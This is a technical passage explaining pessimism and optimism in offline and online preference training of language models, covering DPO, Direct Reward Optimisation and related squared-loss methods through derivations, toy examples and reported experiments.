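# Pessimism and optimism in offline and online preference training of language models

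## Learning from limited feedback: the objective, the data and the uncertainty

Preference training is a late stage in building a large language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a vast body of writing and, usually, to imitate sample answers. Judges, who may be humans or other AI models, compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers then adjust the model so that answers like the chosen ones become more probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA 2 used.

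Judges can compare only a tiny share of the answers a model could give, so training has to extrapolate to the rest, and some of its estimates will be too high. The theory of decisions under uncertainty offers two principles for dealing with this, pessimism and optimism. A pessimistic learner judges each option by the lowest value consistent with the data, so it avoids options it knows little about. An optimistic learner uses the highest such value, so it tries uncertain options and learns from the results. A third view holds that neither correction is necessary because standard training already penalises moving away from the starting model, which gives enough protection.

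### Prompts, comparisons and rewards

A user gives a language model a prompt $x$, and the model returns a response $y$. The model generates the response one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model is therefore a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, a rule that gives every response a probability for a given prompt.

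A preference pair consists of a prompt, the response $y_w$ that won a comparison and the response $y_l$ that lost. Most methods interpret such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

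Two responses with equal rewards have an even chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Developers don't observe $r^*$, so they estimate it by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. This means minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

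The model is a simplification. It cannot represent circular preferences, in which a first response beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Another problem is that a response that is certain to win must have an infinitely higher reward than its rival, as *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out.

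The formula depends only on differences in reward, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. If $r$ fits the data, so does $r$ plus any quantity that depends only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats all such reward functions as equivalent and proves that they imply the same preferences and, under the training objective described next, the same best policy.

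### The KL-regularised objective

A policy that simply maximised the learned reward would give all its probability to whichever response scored highest. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, mention a reward for safety as an example: the policy that maximises it tends to avoid answering at all. The standard objective therefore charges a cost for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the starting model:

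$$J(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as $\pi$ moves probability to responses that are rare under the reference policy. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a small $\beta$ lets $\pi$ move far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Some papers write $\tau$, $\gamma$ or $\eta$ for $\beta$, and others write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$.

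The best policy for a given reward has a closed form, and a short calculation finds it. Take one prompt and write $r(x,y)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The reward and the penalty then merge into a single expression:

$$J = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, but it becomes one on division by its sum over all responses, $Z(x)$. Call that distribution $\pi_r$. The objective is now $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical. The maximum therefore lies at

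$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where the value of the objective is $\beta \log Z(x)$. With $\beta = 1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of one response over another by 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$ the same advantage multiplies them by about 22,000, so a modest error in the reward can dominate the policy. A response that has zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

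The unknown shift in the rewards changes the value but not $\pi_r$. Adding 5 to every reward for a prompt raises the attainable value by 5, and comparisons cannot reveal the change. The shift is harmless when finding the best policy for one reward function, but it matters for pessimism and optimism, which compare values across many reward functions that fit the data. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, remove the ambiguity by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed distribution of responses, the calibration policy. Their method, VPO, uses a single objective, and the sign of one term makes it pessimistic or optimistic.

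### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF in its original form has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then they maximise $J$ with a reinforcement learning algorithm. The usual choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the closed form allows a single step. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

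$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response and is far too expensive to compute. It is the same for both responses to a prompt, however, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. Substituting the expression into the likelihood turns a loss for reward functions into a loss for policies, which is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

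$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward. Each training step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, and pushes harder on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), a regularised regression on logged rewards for single responses, builds on the same closed form.

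### Offline, online and semi-online training

In offline training, the comparisons are fixed before training starts. In online training, the current model generates responses, a judge labels them, and the model learns from the new labels. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) places both on one scale by counting the update steps, $s$, between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Fully online training has $s = 1$, and offline training has $s = \infty$. Training with a value in between, such as $s = 10$ or $s = 100$, is semi-online.

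The terms on-policy and off-policy are easy to confuse with online and offline. Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current model and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organise their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* around this distinction. Ordinary RLHF can be on-policy without collecting new preference labels. PPO is on-policy because it samples fresh responses throughout training, and many authors call it online for that reason. But if its scores come from a reward model that developers fitted once and then froze, the fresh responses add no information about what judges prefer, and uncertainty about the reward shrinks only when new labels arrive.

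How much a dataset can teach depends on its coverage, meaning how well it includes the responses that the target policy would give. If $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data, a common measure of how well $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ is the largest ratio

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that responses are distributed the same way in the data as under the policy. A ratio of 100 means that some response is a hundred times as common under the policy as in the data, and an infinite ratio means that the policy gives responses the data could never contain. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) distinguish two requirements. Global coverage requires a bound on the ratio for every possible policy, which is infeasible for long texts because every possible string would need some minimum probability in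 the data. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF that measures its KL penalty on fresh samples.

Poor coverage also slows learning. Kim, Yun and colleagues (*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, 2026) use a related measure of coverage, $C$, based on numerical features of the responses instead of raw probabilities. They prove that, for large $n$, no offline method can guarantee an error below the order of $C/n$ from $n$ comparisons sampled from the starting policy. If coverage is ten times worse, keeping this bound the same requires ten times as many comparisons.

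For online training the usual yardstick is regret, the total value lost over all $T$ rounds of learning compared with the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(r^*,\pi^*) - J(r^*,\pi_t)\big].$$

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the average regret per round tends to zero. Offline training produces one final policy, so the measure is the gap between that policy's value and the best policy's value.

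### Pessimism and optimism in a small calculation

Suppose that judges compare two answers, A and B, with the same stock answer, and that the share of wins measures quality. Answer A wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and answer B wins its only comparison. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a margin around each observed share. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applies it to choosing among $K$ options, with a margin of $\sqrt{\log(2K/\delta)/(2N)}$ after $N$ observations, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that at least one interval misses the true share. With two answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.047 for A and 1.48 for B, and B's margin is wider than the whole range of possible shares, from 0 to 1.

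| Answer | Comparisons | Observed share of wins | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

A best-fit rule, which picks the option with the highest observed share, chooses B. An upper-bound rule also chooses B, while a lower-bound rule chooses A. The best-fit and upper-bound rules agree only because one judge happened to prefer B in its single comparison. If B had lost, its observed share would be 0 and the best-fit rule would choose A. The other two choices would stay the same, because B's interval would still run from 0 to 1.

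Which rule is sensible depends on whether later comparisons can correct a mistaken choice. Suppose B's true share is 0.25. If the choice is final, choosing B loses 0.35 wins on average on every future occasion. If each choice leads to a new comparison, B's interval narrows, and its upper bound falls below A's after roughly 14 comparisons. The total regret is then about 5 wins. That is a small loss given the chance that B was much better than A, which would have gone undiscovered under the lower-bound rule because it would never have chosen B.

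### Where the two principles come from

Optimism originated in work on the bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that the regret of any consistently good strategy must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. They also used upper confidence bounds to construct strategies that achieve this rate.

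The formal case for pessimism is more recent and comes from offline reinforcement learning, the study of learning to act from a fixed record of past actions. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) trace the failure of the best-fit rule to what they call spurious correlation. Each option's average may be an unbiased estimate, but the rule picks the highest average, which is often high by luck. Options with few observations have the noisiest averages, so they are the most likely to be ranked first by mistake. Subtracting a penalty at least as large as the estimation error removes the loss caused by this effect. The remaining loss is at most twice the average uncertainty along the best policy's path, so poor data about inferior options do no harm.

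Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the best-fit rule can do badly even with favourable data. In their example, the best option always gives a reward of 1/2, and each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. If an inferior option appears once in the data and happens to give 1, the best-fit rule ranks it above the best option. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 observations, there are problems in which the best option makes up over 90% of the data and the best-fit rule still loses almost 0.3 on average. The loss under the lower-bound rule shrinks roughly with $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $C$ measures coverage of the best option alone.

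Jin and colleagues describe the penalty as the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign flipped. The description fits the formula, but the guarantees are not symmetric. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that in a plain bandit, when the best option supplies more than half the data, choosing the most frequent option gives an error that shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. No single setting of the lower-bound rule is optimal both in this case and when the data cover the best option less well.

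Pessimism and optimism thus suit different kinds of data. Xiong and colleagues use both within one theory of KL-regularised training, with pessimism for the fixed dataset and exploration for the online case. Researchers still dispute whether language models need either. Both corrections are difficult to apply in practice because confidence intervals, though easy to compute for two answers, are extremely hard to compute for a large neural network. The greedy method, which optimises the best-fit reward under the KL penalty, differs from the best-fit rule in the calculation above. Its policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, so it collects some information about uncertain responses without seeking them out. The penalty also limits how far errors in the reward can shift the policy.

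### Three responses, one of them unseen

In a toy example of the problem in preference training, one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, each with probability 1/3 under the reference policy. The example reuses the letters A and B with different data. Judges have compared A with B 1,000 times and preferred A in 750 of them. C does not appear in the data. For a real model, almost every possible response is missing from the data.

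The reference probabilities of A and B are equal, so they cancel in the DPO loss, which then depends on the policy only through the ratio $\pi(A)/\pi(B)$. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when this ratio is 3, since $\sigma(\log 3) = 0.75$. The data impose no other condition, so C can have any probability below 1, with A and B splitting the rest three to one.

| $\pi(A)$ | $\pi(B)$ | $\pi(C)$ | DPO loss per comparison | Implied reward of C minus that of B |
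|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.562 | −1.79 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.562 | 0 |
| 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.90 | 0.562 | 3.58 |

Changing $\beta$ alters the required ratio of A to B but leaves C just as unconstrained. *C2-DPO* (2025) gives the general reason: each pair gives one equation for two unknown probabilities, so a line of policies minimizes the loss. Fisch and colleagues give a more extreme result for datasets in which each response appears in only one pair and each pair has one label. Any policy that gives every winner a little probability and the losers none minimizes the loss, even if nearly all the remaining probability goes to responses outside the data.

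Fitting an explicit reward model to the same 1,000 comparisons, instead of using DPO, would leave C's reward equally undetermined, and the closed form would convert whatever number the network produced for C into a probability. The two methods differ when the reference policy gives C zero probability. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a case, with a single comparison between the first two responses. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss in this case, but PPO's KL penalty rules it out.

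*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper, disputes how much that case matters in practice, because training need not reach a given minimum of the loss. It finds that DPO training keeps an unseen response at zero if it starts at zero. The toy case supports the distinction between where the loss is lowest and where training ends. If each response has its own adjustable score, the scores start equal and training follows the gradient, then A's score rises, B's falls by the same amount and C's doesn't change. The final probabilities are about 0.52 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.30 for C. This amounts to giving C a reward midway between those of A and B, which comes from the training procedure and not from any judge.

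In a neural network the responses share parameters, so an update for A and B also changes the probability of C, in a direction that the loss does not control. When Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a synthetic problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that the combined probability of the winning and losing responses gradually declines during DPO training, so probability shifts to responses outside the data. This shift is not always harmful. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that the loss has no explicit gradient that would raise a good response missing from the comparisons, so any improvement beyond the data has to come through shared parameters. Song and colleagues show that such improvement is possible. When the data contain only mediocre responses and the network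 generalises well, both members of a pair should lose probability to a better response that no judge has seen.

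## Direct Reward Optimisation: regularised regression on logged rewards

DPO needs two responses to each prompt because it removes $Z(x)$ by subtracting one reward from the other. Most user feedback does not come in pairs. Someone who presses a thumbs-up button rates one response and never sees an alternative. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, developed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) for records that hold a prompt, one response and a numerical reward, which can be as simple as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Their main argument is that single ratings are cheaper to collect, because comparisons generally come from paid raters, while users produce single ratings on a much larger scale. They also expect comparisons to become harder as models improve, because raters must then choose between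 two strong responses.

### From the closed form to a squared loss

Let $V^*(x)$ stand for $\beta \log Z(x)$, the highest value the objective can reach for a prompt. By the closed form for the best policy $\pi^*$, every response that the reference policy can produce satisfies

$$r(x,y) - V^*(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = 0.$$

DRO replaces $\pi^*$ and $V^*$ with a policy $\pi$ and a value function $V$, both of which it has to learn, and minimises the average square of the left-hand side over the data:

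$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,V) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\mu}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

As before, $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data; $\beta$ is written $\tau$ in the original paper. Training does not require a second response to each prompt, a separate reward model, or text generated by the policy.

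By Theorem 1 of the paper, the pair $(\pi^*, V^*)$ always minimises the loss, and it is the only minimiser if $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to exactly the same responses for every prompt. The pair is a minimiser because the loss is an average of squares, which cannot be negative, and $(\pi^*, V^*)$ makes every square zero. To prove uniqueness, note that any other pair with zero loss must satisfy $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-V(x))/\beta}$ for every response that $\mu$ can produce. If those are all the responses available, their probabilities must sum to 1, which happens only when $V = V^*$. If $\mu$ misses some responses, the probabilities of the others can sum to less than 1, with the remainder on the missing responses, so the argument no longer shows that $V = V^*$.

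The theorem places no other condition on where the data come from. An old model, a human writer or the current policy could have produced the responses. How often a response appears changes how heavily the loss weights errors on it but does not move the minimum, so the same loss can be used for offline and online data.

However, the guarantee is about an average over all of $\mu$, and a real dataset contains only a few responses per prompt. With a single response, the equation for that prompt has two unknowns, $V(x)$ and $\pi(y \mid x)$, so many pairs of values solve it. Which pair training finds depends on how the networks generalise from other prompts.

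### Why the value function is more than a baseline

Reinforcement learning methods often subtract a baseline from the reward to make the updates less noisy. When responses come from the current policy $\pi$, the baseline does not affect the average update, because probabilities sum to 1 and the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ under $\pi$ is therefore zero. Under a different distribution $\mu$, this average is generally not zero, so the baseline changes the direction of training.

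The effect has a simple interpretation. DRO moves the policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\left(r - V - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)\nabla \log \pi\right].$$

Lowering $V$ by $c$ adds $c\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\nabla \log \pi]$, which is the update for plain imitation of the data. A value that is too low thus makes the policy copy the recorded responses, good and bad, while one that is too high pushes probability away from all of them.

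Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong value. Let $V$ stay fixed while the policy $\pi_V$ minimises the loss, and let $V^{\pi}$ be the best-fitting value for a policy $\pi$, which is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the data. Then

$$\left|\log \frac{\pi_V(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right| \le \frac{2}{\beta}\,\max_{y}\left|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x) - V(x)\big)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_V(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)\right|.$$

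The bound is zero if $V$ fits the policy or if the policy matches the data distribution. An error in $V$ is therefore harmless on-policy, but can do more harm as the policy and the data diverge.

The penalty for leaving the reference policy behaves in a similar way. Expanding the square in DRO's loss produces a penalty on the squared log-ratio instead of the KL divergence, and their gradients are

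$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\nabla\left(\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla \log \pi\right], \qquad \nabla \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla \log \pi\right].$$

The two expressions differ only in the distribution of the responses, so they agree when $\mu = \pi$. On-policy, DRO's update is therefore the ordinary update for the KL-regularised objective. Off-policy, only the squared penalty leads to $\pi^*$. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small problem in which all responses come from the reference policy. There, a squared loss of DRO's type converges to $\pi^*$, while the usual reward gradient with a KL penalty does not.

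### DRO-V

The practical algorithm, DRO-V, trains one neural network for the policy and another for the value. Each step draws a batch of records and computes the residual for each one:

$$\delta = r - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If $\delta$ is positive, the response's reward was higher than the two networks together predict, so the step raises both $V(x)$ and the log-probability of the response. If $\delta$ is negative, the step lowers both. These steps change the networks but not the dataset. The exact policy gradient contains an extra factor of $\beta$, which Richemond and colleagues divide out because training worked better without it.

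Each recorded response has a finite target, $r - V$, for $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Updates stop raising the response's probability once this quantity reaches the target, and lower the probability if the quantity overshoots.

### The unseen response again

The example with three responses, equally likely under the reference policy, shows what happens when the support condition fails. This time the data contain rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, with nothing recorded for C, and $\beta = 1$. The loss is zero when

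$$\pi(A) = \tfrac{1}{3}e^{1-V}, \qquad \pi(B) = \tfrac{1}{3}e^{-V}.$$

A and B together take up $1.24\,e^{-V}$, which must not exceed 1. This holds for every $V$ above about 0.21, and C gets the remainder.

| $V$ | $\pi(A)$ | $\pi(B)$ | $\pi(C)$ | Loss | Implied reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0 | −2.01 |
| 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0 | 4.03 |

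The last row fits the data perfectly, although it implies a reward for C four times the highest logged reward. The fit is equally good when C's probability is close to zero, so DRO's loss contains neither pessimism nor optimism about missing responses. DPO also left C's probability undetermined, and replacing comparisons with numerical rewards does not fix this.

The final policy depends partly on where $V$ starts. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, the scores start equal, A and B are equally common in the data, and $V$ learns at the same rate as the policy. If $V$ starts at 0, the average recorded reward of 0.5 is above it, so training raises the combined probability of A and B, and the probability of C falls from 0.33 to about 0.26. If $V$ starts at 1, the average recorded reward is below it, and the probability of C rises to about 0.35.

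### Experiments on UltraFeedback

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO-V on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and scored responses. They trained T5 models, from an older family of Google language models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged which of two responses was better.

The main baseline was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also learns from single responses. Its loss draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. KTO trains only a policy, and Richemond and colleagues object that it assumes the same $Z$ for every prompt in a batch. Because KTO needs binary labels, they labelled a response as desirable if its score was above the batch average.

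| Win rate | 770M parameters | 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V over the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO over the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V over KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The standard deviations on the direct comparisons are at most 1 percentage point, so DRO-V's lead is not noise in the judging. The cause of the lead is less clear. DRO-V learned from the full scores, while KTO learned only whether each score was above a batch average that mixed easy and hard prompts. The tuning was also incomplete, since KTO did best at $\beta = 5$, the largest of the three values tried, and a larger one might have done better. DRO-V did best at the middle value, with win rates over the starting model of 70.5%, 78.9% and 76.6% at $\beta = 0.1$, 1 and 5.

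A further experiment tested the value function, using the smaller model and a shorter run of 10,000 steps. With separate networks and a value that could vary within the batch, DRO-V beat the starting model 76.6% of the time. Using a single value for the whole batch, which is close to KTO's assumption, reduced this to 72.1%. Sharing one network between policy and value lowered the win rate much more, to 55.5% and 57.6%. The value function therefore helps, but 72.1% is still higher than KTO's best result, so other differences between the methods must account for part of the gap.

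The experiments also used only small models and one dataset, and the lead over KTO shrank with the larger model. A single AI judge produced every win rate, and its preferences also determined which checkpoint represented each method. Thumbs-up records from ordinary users motivated the method, but the experiments instead used UltraFeedback, which has several responses for many prompts. Richemond and colleagues describe the study as limited in tasks and scale.

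### Replacing the learned value

Later methods kept the squared loss and looked for ways to avoid training a second network. The simplest is available when the data include at least two responses to the same prompt. For a fixed policy, the best $V$ is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. Substituting it into DRO's loss leaves a variance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mu}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu}\left(r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

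Richemond and colleagues had derived this expression too. They had only one response per prompt, so they could only approximate it with the variance across prompts, and the resulting method, DRO-P, performed worse than DRO-V. Tang and colleagues based Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO) on the variance and proved that $\pi^*$ is its only minimum under the same support condition.

Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, where a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. With fresh samples, ordinary policy gradient training improved test performance by 4% over the reference policy. A version of AGRO that also accounts for how the policy changes its own samples improved it by 7%, averaged over two runs. When all the training responses came from the reference policy, AGRO reached a higher peak performance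 than the KL-regularised policy gradient. Without any penalty, performance collapsed after repeated passes over the data. They warn that learning can still become unstable when the data are extremely off-policy.

Another approach changes the reward so that $Z$ has an exact formula. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses from the reference policy, and rare responses with high rewards dominate it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that for normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile $q$, the share of reference responses that score no higher. If ties are negligible, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were, and so

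$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(q(x,y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta \log Z$ is 0.77. A recorded response's target probability is therefore above its reference probability if the response beats at least 77% of what the reference policy would write, and below it otherwise. The method optimises a different objective from DRO's because it discards how far apart the rewards are. Its optimal policy is roughly equivalent to drawing $1/\beta + 1$ responses, here eleven, from the reference policy and keeping the best.

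Matrenok and colleagues argue that fixed targets prevent probability from drifting towards unseen responses, which pairwise losses allow. In the example above, a known $V$ would fix C's probability, because it would fix those of A and B. For a real model, it would fix only the total probability of all unseen responses, which is close to 1 anyway because any particular long text has a tiny probability. The loss doesn't determine how that total is divided among them.

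The experiments compared QRPO with DPO and two other offline methods: REBEL, which fits differences in reward with a squared loss, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length. Each method had 225 training runs. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares chat responses, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback had length-adjusted win rates of 49.8% with QRPO, 47.0% with SimPO, 39.5% with REBEL and 39.4% with DPO. QRPO, SimPO and DPO tied at 38.8% on Mistral 7B. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, QRPO scored 32.7% and DPO 30.2%. Matrenok and colleagues left out DRO because it trains two networks jointly and has no open implementation, so the results do not show how using the exact $Z$ compares with using a learned value.

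A third option is to estimate $V^*$ before training starts. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, sample $N$ responses to each prompt from the reference policy and compute

$$\hat V^*(x) = \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}\right).$$

The method, A\*-PO, then trains on fresh samples with DRO's squared loss and one response per prompt. Estimating the value is manageable because rewards are 0 or 1 and the estimate uses a large $\beta$ of 1/2. For example, a prompt that the reference policy answers correctly a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.48. Accuracy levelled off at $N = 8$.

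The training stage lowers $\beta$ to 0.001, at which the true value of the same prompt would be 0.9986. The value and the policy then belong to different objectives, so no policy can bring the loss to zero. The bound on errors in $V$ explains why the method can tolerate this mismatch. When training is on-policy, the value affects the noise in the updates but not their average direction.

The usual baseline for such methods is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on MATH, A\*-PO reached 76.2% on the 500-problem test set, against 73.2% for GRPO and 74.4% for PPO. It took 11 hours instead of about 20 and ended with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy. At the two smaller model sizes, it was about as accurate as GRPO. Brantley and colleagues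 also prove that their approach needs no exploration bonus if the reference policy's chance of solving each problem is above some minimum.

### Training on stale samples

Reasoning tasks have become the main use for these losses because a program that checks answers produces the kind of record DRO requires. They are also easier than human preference in one respect, because the checker gives the true reward of any response the model tries, so only the rewards of untried responses are uncertain.

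The scale has grown as well. Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) presents reinforcement learning as a way to keep improving models when the supply of training text is limited. The successor, described in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2*, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, list K2 among the models trained with a squared regression loss, and note that it uses a baseline computed from a group of responses in place of an estimate of $V^*$. In its simplest form such a loss is

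$$\sum_{i}\left(r_i - \bar r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated it. The average is always at or below $V^*$, and the two converge as $\beta$ grows.

At this scale, one copy of the model generates responses while another learns from them, and the generating copy falls behind. The common remedy multiplies each update by an importance weight, the ratio of the two copies' probabilities for the same text, but these ratios can be very noisy. OAPL, a method from Ritter and colleagues, avoids them. It uses DRO's loss with the lagging copy as the reference policy and estimates $V^*$ from the group with the formula in A\*-PO. Because the reference policy also generates the data, the support condition in Theorem 1 holds by construction. But the reference changes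 every time the copies synchronise, and nothing keeps the model close to its starting point. With a learned reward, that would remove much of the protection the KL penalty normally provides.

In the mathematics experiments, OAPL trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with synchronisation only every 50 updates, while GRPO with importance weights could lag by at most one update. OAPL was more accurate on all three competition benchmarks, and only GRPO's responses lost diversity during training. For programming, OAPL trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two rounds on fixed datasets, with about 400 updates between synchronisations. This model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same base model with a modified GRPO, and used about 200,000 generated responses instead of 650,000. However, Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of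 60.6%, and they report the best of four OAPL checkpoints.

A paper from May 2026 reconsiders why such training works without importance weights. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) finds that the policy a squared loss aims for depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The analysis of DRO gives one way to see the connection with pessimism. When $V$ is fixed, the policy that minimises the loss satisfies

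$$\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = r - V - \frac{\pi}{\mu}\left(V^{\pi} - V\right).$$

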